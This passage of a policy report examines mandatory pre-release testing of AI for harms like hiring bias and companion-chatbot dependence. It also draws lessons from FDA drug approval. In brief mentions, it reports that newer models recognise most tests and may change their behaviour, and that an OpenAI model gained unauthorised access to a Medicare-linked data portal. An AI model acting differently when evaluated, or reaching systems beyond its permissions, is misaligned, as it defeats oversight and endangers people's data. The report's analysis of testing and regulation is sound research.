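|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 120 | 54 | 45% | 1.00 |
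| White women | 60 | 21 | 35% | 0.78 |
| Black men | 80 | 26 | 32.5% | 0.72 |
| Black women | 40 | 9 | 22.5% | 0.50 |

The selection rate is 30 percent for all women and 40 percent for all men, so the women's ratio is 0.75. The ratio for all Black applicants compared with all white applicants is 0.70. Neither ratio shows that the tool selects Black women half as often as white men. If a tool gives scores instead of recommendations, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median.

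This is a real test of a societal harm, and anyone with the data can repeat it. But it is narrow, because it ignores age and disability and doesn't measure whether the tool picks good employees. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer could post the ratio of 0.50 and keep using the tool, though rejected applicants might cite the figure in a lawsuit under other laws.

Very few employers have posted audit reports or notices to candidates. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might. They found audit reports from 18 employers, about 5 percent, and notices from 13.

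The other 373 employers were not necessarily breaking the law. Some may not have used such a tool, and others could argue that the law didn't cover theirs, since it applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under the city's rules, this usually means the tool's output has to outweigh every other factor in the decision. An employer that has a recruiter glance at each recommendation can decide that the law doesn't cover its tool, and doesn't have to tell anyone. The researchers call the result "null compliance" because an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer has violated the law.

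The city has done little to find out. *Enforcement of Local Law 144*, a December 2025 audit by State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli's office, found that the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, relied mainly on complaints and received only two between July 2023 and June 2025. When the comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 helpline, operators failed to direct three-quarters of them properly. A complaint system was likely to work badly anyway, because applicants rarely know that software rejected them.

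The department had also reviewed the websites of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same 32 companies and found at least 17 possible cases. This is probably the clearest evidence on enforcement in any of these examples, because both offices were checking compliance with the same law and the auditors found more by looking more carefully.

The penalties are also low. A first violation costs up to $500 and later ones up to $1,500. Each day of use counts separately, so the total could become large, but only if the department opens a case. Employers have faced little risk from posting nothing, while posting an unfavorable ratio could give a rejected applicant's lawyer evidence to use against them.

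### Colorado and Australia

Colorado's AI Act, signed in May 2024, was the first broad state law in the United States on high-risk AI. It would have applied to systems that play a substantial part in decisions about jobs, education, loans, housing, insurance, health care, and government and legal services. Developers would have had to document how they evaluated these systems for discrimination, and the organisations using them would have had to complete regular impact assessments. The state attorney general could have sought up to $20,000 per violation, but no regulator would have reviewed the assessments before an organisation used a system.

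Legislators postponed the law's start from February to June 2026. President Trump criticised the law in an executive order in December 2025, and in April 2026 xAI sued to block it on free-speech grounds. In May 2026, before the law took effect, the legislature replaced it with a narrower one that starts in January 2027. The new version drops the impact assessments and relies mainly on notices and explanations to the people affected. The original mandate therefore never produced a required assessment. It may have encouraged some companies to prepare, but companies that waited avoided that expense.

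Australia's proposal is newer and deals with different harms. On 10 November 2026 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced legislation that would require all frontier AI companies operating in the country to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security controls and report incidents quickly, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). A new regulator could impose significant penalties. The government accepted all 18 recommendations from a review of AI security breaches, which it had ordered after an OpenAI model gained unauthorised access to a data portal linked to Medicare, the national health insurance system.

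The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) likewise connects the plan to fears about hacking. None of the duties reported so far concerns bias, dependence or manipulation. It is also unclear whether evaluators would have to finish before a model's release, or whether the regulator could delay a release. The legislation could still add such provisions. A duty to admit independent evaluators would help in testing for societal harms if Parliament let the regulator decide what the evaluators look for.

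### Which features went with real testing

Three features may explain why some mandates led to more testing than others: a named test, an enforcer who checks, and the power to stop a product.

| Mandate | Named test | Official check | Power to stop a product | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's Interim Measures | Yes, with pass marks | Before launch | Before launch | 1,245 services filed, with results unpublished |
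| EU rules for high-risk systems | Standards mostly unfinished | Usually after sale | After sale | Main duties begin in December 2027 |
| EU rules for the largest models | Chosen by the developer | Reports to the AI Office | After release | Enforcement began in August 2026 |
| Digital Services Act | No | On request | After launch | TikTok Lite rewards withdrawn |
| Local Law 144 | Yes, without a pass mark | Rarely | No | 18 of 391 employers posted audits |

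China is the only place that has all three, and the only one where officials routinely test products before release. That fits the argument for a regulator that can withhold approval, but it is one country, and companies there have many other reasons to obey the government. A European or American developer that disliked a regulator's questions could sue, as xAI did in Colorado. Testing in China is also most thorough for the things the government most wants to suppress, and an approval regulator elsewhere could likewise follow its government's priorities.

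Local Law 144 shows that a precise test is not enough. The impact ratio is better defined than anything in the European code, but hardly anyone checked whether employers had calculated it. The TikTok Lite case suggests that a determined enforcer can get quick results without a precise test, but it led to a withdrawal rather than evidence about harm. A regulator that wants that evidence probably needs both a precise test and determined enforcement.

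It also matters who decides whether the law applies. The European Commission designates the platforms its rules cover, so TikTok could not privately decide it was exempt. In China, an app must publicly display the name and filing or registration number of the model it uses, which makes an unfiled product fairly easy to spot. New York let each employer decide for itself and keep the decision private. Requiring every large employer to state publicly whether it uses a screening tool would be an easy improvement. The city could then concentrate on employers that reported using one but posted no audit, and check a sample of those that reported not using one.

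None of these laws has yet produced a public result on whether a companion chatbot makes teenagers dependent on it. China comes closest, because its regulator can keep such an app offline and its rules now name dependence as a harm. Its officials still need an agreed way to tell an app that fosters dependence from one that teenagers simply enjoy.

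## Can societal harms be measured before release?

China's lack of a test for dependence is part of a wider problem. A legal duty to test for a harm is only as useful as the test itself. Tests of the model alone are quick and fairly cheap, but *Reality Check* (2025) argues that their biggest weakness is leaving out how people interpret AI output and act on it. Trials with people capture some of this, but they take weeks or months and are usually too small to find rare harms.

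### What tests of the model measure well

Tests of the model work best for failures that are common and easy to recognise. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that if a model answers 1 percent of prompts harmfully, a tester who tries 299 prompts has a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one harmful answer. Finding no harmful answers on 520 prompts, the size of one well-known benchmark, is therefore good evidence that the rate is below 1 percent, but it barely helps to distinguish a rate of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 2,000. These conclusions assume that the prompts resemble what users will type.

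How consistent benchmark results are also depends on the harm being tested. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) tested 13 open models with every combination of the prompts and scoring methods from five popular benchmarks. The benchmarks ranked the models similarly on concrete misuse such as fraud, but not on privacy, hate or political campaigning, which depend more on context. The scoring method affected the results more than the prompts did, so a company that chooses its own scoring method can change its result without changing its model.

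The difficulty is clearest for bias. In *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) ran ten bias tests on ten frontier models, using questions about gender and 40 occupations. Eight detected bias. The other two found almost none because the newest models nearly always give the neutral answer. One of those two tests was BBQ, the benchmark that *Certified Safe* suggested a model might have to pass before approval.

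The eight tests produced different rankings of which models were the most biased. Agreement between the rankings was 0.07 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings), which is no better than chance. The direction of the bias also varied. Models mostly favoured women when they had to choose between equal candidates, but their free writing tended to follow the usual stereotypes, so a company could honestly publish either result.

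Guey and colleagues added six older or smaller models to check whether the original models were too similar to rank. Several tests then gave more consistent results across sets of questions, but the tests still disagreed with each other, probably because they measure different things that are all called bias. The study was small, with at most 40 questions per test, so it could have missed weak agreement.

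A bias score may also fail to predict a model's decisions. In *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, Abdullah X (2026) asked eight models to guess people's social status from Chilean surnames, then had them score applicants for jobs, fellowships, university places and legal aid. The applicants' records were identical except for the names. Seven models clearly associated elite surnames with higher status than common ones, and for Gemini 3.6 Flash the gap was 62 points out of 100. Yet the surnames had almost no effect on most models' decisions, including Gemini's. The models with the strongest associations were not reliably the ones that favoured elite applicants, though eight models are too few to rule out a link.

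A regulator that relied on the association test could therefore have blocked a model that treated applicants fairly. It could also approve a model that declines to guess anyone's status but still marks some applicants down. It would be safer to test the decision itself, as New York's impact ratio does for hiring tools, but this requires knowing what the model will be used for.

These problems extend beyond bias. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 articles from leading conferences to see whether benchmarks measure what they claim to, a property called construct validity. According to Abdullah X's summary, the review found recurring weaknesses in how benchmarks define abstract concepts and turn them into scores.

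### Simulated patients and teenagers

Developers and researchers increasingly test models on mental health by having a second model play the user, as OpenAI does in its newer tests. In *SAFE-Teen* (2026), a benchmark for chatbots that talk to teenagers, clinicians wrote the cases and a model acted them out in conversations of up to 20 exchanges. Clinicians rated some of the conversations for realism, but no adolescents checked the simulated teenagers' replies. *VERA-MH* (2026), which describes a similar benchmark, warns that nobody has settled what a realistic conversation should look like. Clinicians are used to therapy transcripts, but people are usually much more direct with a chatbot.

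There is now good evidence that simulated patients are too alike. *The Average Patient* (2026) compared 17 models playing psychiatric patients with real people who had the same total scores on standard questionnaires. On a common depression questionnaire, two real people's answers differed 3.0 to 8.6 times as much as those of two simulated patients from the same model. The simulated patients also reported nearly every symptom at a middling level, while real people often had some symptoms severely and others not at all.

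A chatbot could therefore do well with simulated patients and still fail a fifteen-year-old who sleeps badly and avoids her friends but says she isn't sad. Giving the simulator real patients' symptoms restored half to two-thirds of the missing variation in interviews, so better simulations are possible. But as the Stanford HAI scholars point out, benchmarks measure only how a model behaves and cannot support claims about what happens to patients.

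Recent models are also increasingly able to recognise tests, which may change how they behave. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) found in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9 percent of traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4 percent of real ChatGPT conversations. Test recognition matters less in trials with real users, because their messages look much like ordinary use and researchers can measure changes in the people as well as the model's answers.

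### Trials with people

In a randomised trial, researchers assign people to different versions of a product by chance, so any later difference between the groups probably comes from the product. Fang, Liu and colleagues ran such a trial for the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025). They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They divided participants into nine groups, each with one mode (text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice) and one type of conversation (personal topics, non-personal topics or anything they liked).

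The researchers measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and excessive or compulsive use of it. On average, participants ended the month slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less. Because every group used a chatbot, the trial cannot show whether the chatbot or something else, such as the holidays, caused either change.

Comparisons between the groups are more reliable. After adjusting for time spent, people who used either voice were less lonely and less dependent than people who typed, though these advantages faded with heavy use. People who discussed personal topics became slightly lonelier than those who chose their own topics, but less dependent. Some of these results were surprising, because a regulator might well have guessed that an engaging voice and personal conversation would be the riskiest features.

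The result most relevant to companion chatbots is that people who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended up lonelier, more dependent and less sociable. It is also the hardest to interpret, because the researchers did not assign how long people used the chatbot beyond the daily minimum. They adjusted for how lonely participants were at the start, but people whose month was going badly may still have used the chatbot more.

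The trial is also weak evidence about lonely teenagers. The average participant was 40 years old and used the chatbot for 5.3 minutes a day, and most had never used a companion app. Averages can also hide the people most at risk. A related study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), analysed more than 3 million conversations and found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional signals.

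A larger trial measured dependence more directly. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, adjusted a model's internal workings to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to relationship-seeking. In the trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one version every weekday for four weeks, and another 1,506 talked to one version once.

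After a month, the relationship-seeking versions made people about 6 points sadder at parting, on a 100-point scale, than the cold versions did. They also made people want more AI companionship in future, but did not improve their emotional or social health. A single conversation did not increase people's desire for AI companionship a month later, so a one-day test would have missed that increase.

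Kirk and colleagues looked for people who came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, which they treat as a sign that dependency is forming. About one additional person showed this pattern for every 23 who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a cold one. When the conversations were also emotional, it was one additional person for every 11. The pattern is based on people's ratings and isn't a diagnosis, but it shows that researchers can measure something close to dependence within a month.

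Two other trials are smaller or concern a different kind of product:

- *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) describes a six-week trial of a wellbeing app at several institutions. It found small benefits, such as feeling calmer.
- *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness, and four weeks later the word games had proved more habit-forming.

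*Living with AI Companions* (2026) found that sustained AI companionship predicted lower wellbeing, through less contact with people. This does not prove that the companions caused the lower wellbeing, since unhappy people may be more likely to keep using them. Long studies also tend to lose participants. They will understate the harm if the unhappiest users drop out, and overstate it if the users who leave have made friends and deleted the app.

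### The arithmetic of rare harms

Even a perfectly run trial can be too small to detect a rare harm. If a companion chatbot caused a serious harm, such as a suicide attempt, in 1 user in 10,000, a trial would need about 30,000 participants to have a 95 percent chance of including at least one case (the chance is 1 − 0.9999ⁿ for n participants). A trial the size of Fang and colleagues' would have about a 9 percent chance.

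A single suicide attempt by a teenager who used a chatbot would be weak evidence of harm, because some teenagers attempt suicide without ever using one. Researchers need a comparison group and far more people. A standard approximation for the number needed in each group is n = 16p(1 − p)/d², where p is the usual rate and d is the increase they want to detect. With groups of that size, they have about an 80 percent chance of detecting an increase of d at the 5 percent significance level. To detect a rise from 0.1 to 0.12 percent, they would need 16 × 0.001 × 0.999 / 0.0002², or roughly 400,000 people in each group.

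The table applies both formulas to harms of different frequencies.

| How common the harm is | Participants for a 95% chance of seeing one case | People in each group to detect a rise of one-fifth | People affected among a billion users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 3,600 | 100 million |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 39,600 | 10 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | About 400,000 | 1 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 | About 4 million | 100,000 |

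The small rise from 0.1 to 0.12 percent would mean 200,000 more people harmed among a billion users, or 200 more for a companion app with a million users.

Dependence is much easier to study. If about 23 percent of people show the pattern that Kirk and colleagues found, then by the same formula a trial would need roughly 1,500 people per group to detect one additional case for every 23 people, or about 340 per group to detect one for every 11. A company could afford a trial of that size, though recruiting teenagers would be harder than recruiting adults.

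Researchers can also study a more common warning sign, such as suicidal thoughts instead of attempts, which requires fewer participants. But Kaur points out that medicine accepts such a substitute only if it predicts the outcome that matters. A chatbot might reduce the number of users who report suicidal thoughts while making a few users much worse.

### Releasing in stages

Since no practical trial can find the rarest harms, some testing has to happen while the public is using the product. In a staged release, the company gives the product to a small group first and expands access if nothing goes wrong. If the company chooses the first group at random, the people still waiting can serve as the comparison group.

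A company adding a companion persona to a general chatbot with a billion users could offer it to 400,000 randomly chosen adults and compare them with another 400,000 who don't have it. The two groups would make up less than 0.1 percent of its users, but they would be large enough for the company to detect the rise from 0.1 to 0.12 percent that an ordinary trial could not. A start-up with 50,000 users could not do this alone, so a regulator would have to combine data from many apps.

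A staged release is useful only if the company measures the right thing for long enough. OpenAI first tried its flattering GPT-4o update on a small share of users, but it looked at whether they liked the update. A trial by Kirk and colleagues suggests why such ratings can mislead. The relationship-seeking versions began 11 points ahead in how engaging people found them, but the lead shrank to 4 points by the twentieth session. Sadness at parting rose most in the final week, so a company that expanded access after three days of good ratings would have missed most of the attachment.

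The company should also decide in advance what result would stop the expansion. It needs to know what happens to users outside the app, too. Chat logs won't show that a user has stopped seeing friends or gone to hospital, and they end when a user deletes the app. Surveys can fill some of the gap, as could medical records if users consent. The first group of users also bears a risk that nobody has measured yet, which is harder to justify when they are children.

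A regulator could make staged release part of approval. For example, it could let a companion chatbot launch with a limited number of users, and raise the limit as the company's monitoring produced evidence about its effects.

### Regulating what nobody can measure well

Opponents of mandatory testing can reasonably argue that a regulator should not set a pass mark for something it cannot measure. Companies will also design their products to do well on a bad measure, as many have with the four-fifths rule for hiring. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) calls one version of this problem "proxy displacement", in which a convenient score replaces a complicated outcome without evidence that the two are connected. If a law had required good scores on BBQ, nearly every new frontier model might now pass, including models that show bias on other tests.

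Supporters of mandatory testing reply that good measures are expensive, and companies have little reason to pay for them until someone requires the results. Kaur cites medicine as a precedent. Early drug approvals treated the absence of harm in small trials as evidence of safety, and regulators required trials large enough to support their claims only after failures such as thalidomide. In December 2025 the Stanford scholars knew of no public or non-profit institution that independently evaluated mental-health chatbots. The evaluator they propose and required reporting would together create steady demand for better tests.

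This reply is convincing for dependence, because researchers already have questionnaires for it and have used them in trials with hundreds or thousands of people. Researchers mostly lack money, access to unreleased products, and agreement on how much dependence is too much. A mandate could help with all of these, provided the regulator could replace tests that stopped being informative.

Harms that take years to appear or depend on millions of people using a product, such as stunted social development or a loss of public trust, are harder to measure before release. A regulator could require a plan for monitoring these harms before launch, but could not sensibly demand proof of safety.

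### Comparing test scores with later harm

Researchers would have to compare test scores with the harm that followed a model's release to determine how useful pre-release tests are. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI have come closest to doing this. They take recent ChatGPT conversations, remove the old model's last reply and have the new model write another. An automated grader counts the bad replies, and the researchers repeat the count on real conversations after release.

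OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports forecasts of how often GPT-5.4 would show 20 kinds of bad behaviour. The researchers made these forecasts by simulating deployment, and also checked the method on earlier models. The typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. When the rate of a behaviour changed substantially between models, the method predicted the direction correctly 84 percent of the time. The researchers revised the GPT-5.4 forecasts after the model's release, but before they looked at the results.

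The method did worse on emotional reliance. Williams and colleagues forecast 10.6 bad replies per 100,000, close to the previous model's 12.6, but the actual rate more than doubled to 32.1. A company relying on the forecast would not have expected this increase. The method also cannot be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

Outsiders can use a version of this method. Replacing OpenAI's private conversations with an older public collection of chatbot conversations raised the average error from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, which is still accurate enough to be useful. The maker of a new companion app, with no past conversations to use, could also start with public conversations, though people may talk to a companion quite differently.

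But the study counted bad replies and didn't measure harm to people. Nobody knows how many of those 32 replies in 100,000 left someone more dependent, or whether a few users received most of them. A better study would cover a few dozen launches, including companion apps, and record each product's test scores before release. Independent researchers would then follow random samples of people with and without access for at least a year, measuring dependence, loneliness and self-harm. If products with worse scores did more harm, a regulator could justify a pass mark based on those scores. If they didn't, the regulator should spend its money on trials and monitoring.

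## What drug approval shows about the benefits and costs of gatekeeping

Drug regulators have required controlled trials before sale for more than sixty years. Their record is the main precedent for an "FDA for AI", which a range of people have proposed since 2017, according to the AI Now Institute. Economists have often estimated the costs of drug approval, but Danzon and Keuffel (2014), in *Regulation of the Pharmaceutical-Biotechnology Industry*, found only one significant attempt to weigh the costs of the main US law against its benefits.

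### From labels to proof

The Food and Drugs Act of 1906 worked much like a disclosure law. It regulated labels but let makers sell untested drugs, according to the FDA's *Part I*, an agency history. Labels had to list any of eleven dangerous ingredients, such as heroin and cocaine, and could not be false or misleading. In 1911 the Supreme Court ruled that the ban on false labels did not cover false claims of a cure. Congress amended the law the next year, but officials had to prove that the maker intended to defraud customers, and they lost several cases. Banbar, a worthless "cure" for diabetes, stayed legal, according to the FDA's *Part II*.

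In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company made a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug for treating infections. According to *Certified Safe*, its laboratory checked the flavour, appearance and fragrance, and the company shipped 633 crates. The liquid contained a poison used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died, many of them children. Selling the same liquid as a "solution" would have been legal, so officials could charge the company only because it had called the product an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol.

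In 1938, after considering a new drug bill for five years, Congress passed a law requiring companies to send the FDA reports of their safety tests before selling a new drug. The law also recognised habit formation, a harm that matters for chatbots, by requiring the words "Warning—May be habit forming" on drugs containing certain substances. A new drug could go on sale after 60 days unless the FDA refused the application or extended its review to 180 days. The agency had to meet these deadlines for every application, and companies had filed 13,000 by 1962.

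In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative that doctors abroad also prescribed for morning sickness. The FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, thought the evidence was too thin and refused to approve it despite pressure from the company. By the autumn of 1961, foreign health officials had linked the drug to severe birth defects, which eventually affected thousands of children.

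The old law was therefore enough to keep thalidomide off the American market. The Cato Institute (2024), a libertarian think tank, quotes two drug researchers who think the rules that Congress passed in response would not have stopped the drug. But Merrell had given thalidomide to nearly 20,000 Americans as an experimental drug, according to the FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations*, and the agency found 17 cases of birth defects. The law barely regulated such distribution. An AI company can similarly reach many people before the official launch by calling a release a "preview".

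Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating drug prices and doubtful new drugs since 1959, and the thalidomide scandal gave him the votes for a stricter law. The Kefauver-Harris Amendments of 1962 changed what a company had to prove and what happened if officials did not act on its application.

| Law | What a company had to show before selling a new drug | Result if the agency did nothing |
|---|---|---|
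| 1906 | Nothing | The company could sell at once |
| 1938 | That the drug was safe | The company could sell after 60 days |
| 1962 | That the drug was safe and effective | The company could not sell |

The U.S. Congress' *Drug Amendments of 1962* (1962) gives the FDA 180 days, or longer if the company agrees, to approve an application or offer the company a hearing. If the FDA misses that deadline, the drug stays off the market. From 1938 until then, a company could sell a drug if the FDA did not act in time, so the 1962 law moved the risk of a slow review from the FDA to the company.

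To show that a drug is effective, a company needs "substantial evidence" from "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts. The drug has to do what its label claims but does not have to work better than older drugs. The law also gave the FDA control over tests on people and required researchers to get patients' consent, with some exceptions. If a drug posed an imminent hazard, the government could suspend its approval immediately.

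### What each phase of a trial decides

A company first tests a new drug on animals and sends the results to the FDA. It may begin testing on people after 30 days unless the agency objects. This is the only stage at which the company can still proceed without the agency's explicit approval. The human trials usually go through three phases before the FDA decides whether to approve the drug, and sometimes a fourth afterward.

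| Phase | Typical participants | Main question | Decision that follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 20 to 100 people, often healthy | Is the drug toxic, and at what dose? | The company chooses a dose or stops |
| II | Up to several hundred patients | Does the drug seem to work? | The company drops the drug or plans a large trial, usually after talking to the FDA |
| III | Several hundred to several thousand patients | Does it work better than a placebo or another drug, and what harm does it do? | The FDA approves the drug or refuses |
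| IV | Patients using the approved drug | Does it cause rare or delayed harm? | The FDA can change the label or withdraw approval |

Most Phase III trials are randomised, and neither the patients nor their doctors know who is getting the drug. Regulators first wanted these trials to prove that a drug worked. Danzon and Keuffel explain that the trials have grown because regulators also use them to look for rare side effects and harm from long-term use. By the late 1990s, the average application covered 5,303 participants. Recent trials of a vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in infants, enrolled 70,000.

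Testing in phases limits how many people a bad drug can hurt, which matters because only about one in ten drugs that enter human trials is approved. The maker of a companion chatbot could also test in phases. It might start with 50 adults for a week, which would be enough to catch a persona that begs users not to leave, and recruit teenagers only after fixing the obvious faults.

### How many drugs did not work

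The best evidence for the benefits of the 1962 law comes from a review of older drugs. Congress told the FDA to check whether the drugs it had approved since 1938 on evidence of safety alone worked. From 1966 to 1969, thirty panels of six experts each examined about 3,400 products with 16,000 approved uses. They found only 12 percent of the products effective for everything their makers claimed. After considering further evidence and holding hearings, the FDA had concluded by 1984 that about a third of the new drugs approved between 1938 and 1962 were ineffective.

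Doctors had been prescribing some of these drugs for more than twenty years. Patients usually can't tell whether a drug works, because many would have recovered anyway. The economic historian Marc Law gives this as a reason to doubt that markets alone will ensure good drugs. Similarly, a lonely person who feels better after using a chatbot for a month usually can't tell whether the chatbot helped.

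A drug officially failed the review if it lacked substantial evidence that it worked, so some of the one-third that failed may have been effective but never had a good trial. The review also counted products rather than patients, and some of the worthless products may have sold very little.

The review has also been very slow. According to the FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)*, the agency issued a final decision on one group of hormone products in May 2026, and a few cases are still open. The drugs in those cases may stay on sale until the agency decides. Companion chatbots are already on sale too, so a law that required evidence about them without setting a deadline could also leave them on sale while a decision is pending.

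### What the 1962 law cost

*An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (Peltzman, 1973) gives the best-known estimate of the law's cost. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical entities (drugs with an active ingredient that nobody had sold before) per year from 1951 to 1962, and 16.1 per year from 1963 to 1970.

To find out how much of this drop the law had caused, Peltzman estimated the number of new drugs that companies would have introduced without it. He fitted an equation to data from 1948 to 1962, assuming that companies planned new drugs according to recent prescription sales and spending on doctors. The equation predicted about 41 new drugs a year for the following years, so he attributed the entire drop to the law.

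Britain provides a rough check on Peltzman's estimate, because it did not require proof of effectiveness until 1971. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960 and 1961, but only 0.52 times as many from 1966 to 1971. This suggests that the number of new drugs in America fell to 46 percent of what it would otherwise have been, which broadly agrees with the 34 percent from Peltzman's equation. The comparison may understate the effect, because British companies also sold drugs in America and may have dropped some that could not meet the new American rules.

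Peltzman then asked whether the new drugs that still reached the market were better. He reasoned that if the law had mainly removed useless drugs, these should have won a larger share of the market than new drugs had before the law, but he found little sign of this. He estimated that patients lost much more because useful drugs never appeared than they saved by not buying useless ones, and concluded that the law's net effect was like a 5 to 10 percent tax on all drug spending.

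Critics such as the economist Peter Temin questioned these methods. The number of new drugs had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed. Peltzman's equation attributes that fall to market conditions, but it is based on only 15 years of data, and an equation can fit the past and still predict badly. Thalidomide may also have made companies and doctors more cautious, and the easiest discoveries may have been running out. The comparison with Britain partly answers these last two objections, since both factors would have affected Britain as well.

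Peltzman's use of sales to measure quality is harder to defend. Sales would show which drugs were good if doctors could recognise useless ones, but the review of older drugs suggests that doctors often could not. Peltzman did get a similar result when he used experts' ratings instead. However, his study left out drug safety, which is much of what people want from a drug regulator.

The law also reduced the number of new products that combined old ingredients or sold them under new brand names, from 298 a year to 94. Patients may not have missed these. Danzon and Keuffel think Peltzman may have understated the law's benefits and overstated its costs, but other research also found substantial costs. One study they describe estimated that the law multiplied the cost of developing each new drug by 2.3. The law probably kept many useful drugs from patients, but nobody knows whether the net loss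 was as large as Peltzman thought.

Part of the cost of approval is the same regardless of how many people use the product, so it is hardest to recover on products for small groups. Congress responded in 1983 with the Orphan Drug Act, which gave makers of drugs for rare diseases a tax credit for half the cost of their trials and seven years of protection from similar drugs. A chatbot designed for deaf teenagers might need similar help, since its trial could cost as much as a trial of a product with millions of users.

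### The drug lag

Some drugs reached American patients years after Europeans had them, a delay critics called the drug lag. The average time from a drug's first patent application anywhere in the world to FDA approval rose from 3.5 years in the 1950s to almost 6 in the 1960s and 14 in the mid-1980s, according to research that Danzon and Keuffel cite. The more important drugs reached approval faster, partly because companies put more effort into them.

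The standard of proof caused only part of the delay. A 1979 article on the Cato Institute's website blamed deeper problems in drug regulation, but it reported that Congress's auditors mostly wanted better working practices at the FDA and the drug companies. The United States has not lagged behind the main European markets since the 1990s and may lead them, although companies still have to prove that their drugs work. Faster work at the FDA can explain only part of this change, because European countries had meanwhile adopted similar requirements and their price controls gave companies a reason to delay launches there.

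Approving a harmful drug is also a more visible mistake than delaying a good one. Reporters can interview someone who was hurt by an approved drug, but a patient who died waiting for a good one may never have known it existed. A 1977 essay, also on the Cato Institute's website, observed that there was no obvious way to decide whether the FDA approved or rejected drugs too readily, partly because the answer depends on people's values. A regulator of companion chatbots would similarly hear more from the parents of injured teenagers than from isolated people whom a chatbot might have helped.

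### What deadlines and fees do to an agency

In 1992, Congress dealt with the delays by letting the FDA charge drug companies for reviewing their applications. In return, the FDA agreed to targets for finishing its reviews, now usually six months for drugs that meet an unmet medical need and ten months for others. The fees came to $573 million in 2010.

With more reviewers, the FDA cut the median approval time for the first group from 14.9 months in 1993 to 6.7 months in 2003. Before the fees, some kinds of company got faster reviews than others, but a study of the first few years afterwards found no such advantage.

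A company pays the fee whether or not its drug is approved, so the FDA does not earn more by approving it. The pressure comes from the deadlines, because missing them may cause the agency trouble when Congress renews the fees every five years.

Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) found in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* that the FDA approved an unusually large number of drugs in the last two months before a review deadline. These drugs were more likely than others to be withdrawn later for safety reasons or to receive a severe warning. FDA staff disputed the data, and the researchers corrected some of it but still found a link. Few drugs are withdrawn, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The link might exist because difficult cases take longer to review, but that would not explain why drugs approved after the deadline had fewer of these problems.

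The economist Mary Olson found a larger loss of safety from the faster reviews in general. Danzon and Keuffel report her estimate that the fee law led to 61 to 83 percent more deaths from reported drug reactions. Even on her most pessimistic assumptions, this harm offset only 8 percent of the years of life that patients gained from getting drugs sooner. Congress's auditors found no significant change in the share of drugs withdrawn, but they did not adjust for other causes.

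Delay matters less for a companion chatbot than for a cancer drug, so Congress should let a chatbot regulator extend a deadline when the evidence is unclear, without risking any income it gets from fees.

### Lighter routes to market

The FDA reviews some products through lighter procedures than its full process. Some of these procedures look better suited to software that changes often, but each of those has had at least one serious failure.

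Most new medical devices that need the FDA's permission get it under a 1976 law that requires the maker to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. This usually doesn't take a clinical trial. Most medical devices that use AI have taken this route. An artificial hip from DePuy, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, also took it in 2005. The hip's metal parts rubbed together and shed particles into patients' bodies, and about one in eight patients needed another operation within five years. DePuy recalled the hip and a related version in 2010, after surgeons around the world had implanted about 93,000 of them.

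Even if each device is similar to the one before it, the last can be very different from the first. Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013), in *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip*, traced one hip implant's predecessors through 95 devices over more than five decades. Chatbots could change this way much faster. If a regulator accepted any update that raised users' dependence by no more than 5 percent over the previous version, dependence could be 63 percent higher after ten updates (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63). The regulator could prevent this by comparing every update with the last version that had been through a full trial.

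Accelerated approval lets a company sell a drug for a serious condition based on an early sign that it will probably help, such as a shrinking tumour. The company must then confirm the benefit. In 2011 the FDA approved Makena, a drug for preventing premature birth, because a trial had found fewer births before 37 weeks. That result suggested, but did not prove, that babies would be healthier. In 2019 a second trial, with about 1,700 women, found no benefit. The FDA withdrew approval in 2023, by which time women had been taking an apparently ineffective drug for twelve years.

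Companies also have less reason to finish research quickly once a product is on sale. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled 26 of their 85 commitments to do follow-up research. A regulator could approve a companion chatbot after a four-week trial measuring dependence and ask for a one-year trial measuring its effect on friendships, but the approval should expire automatically if the results don't arrive.

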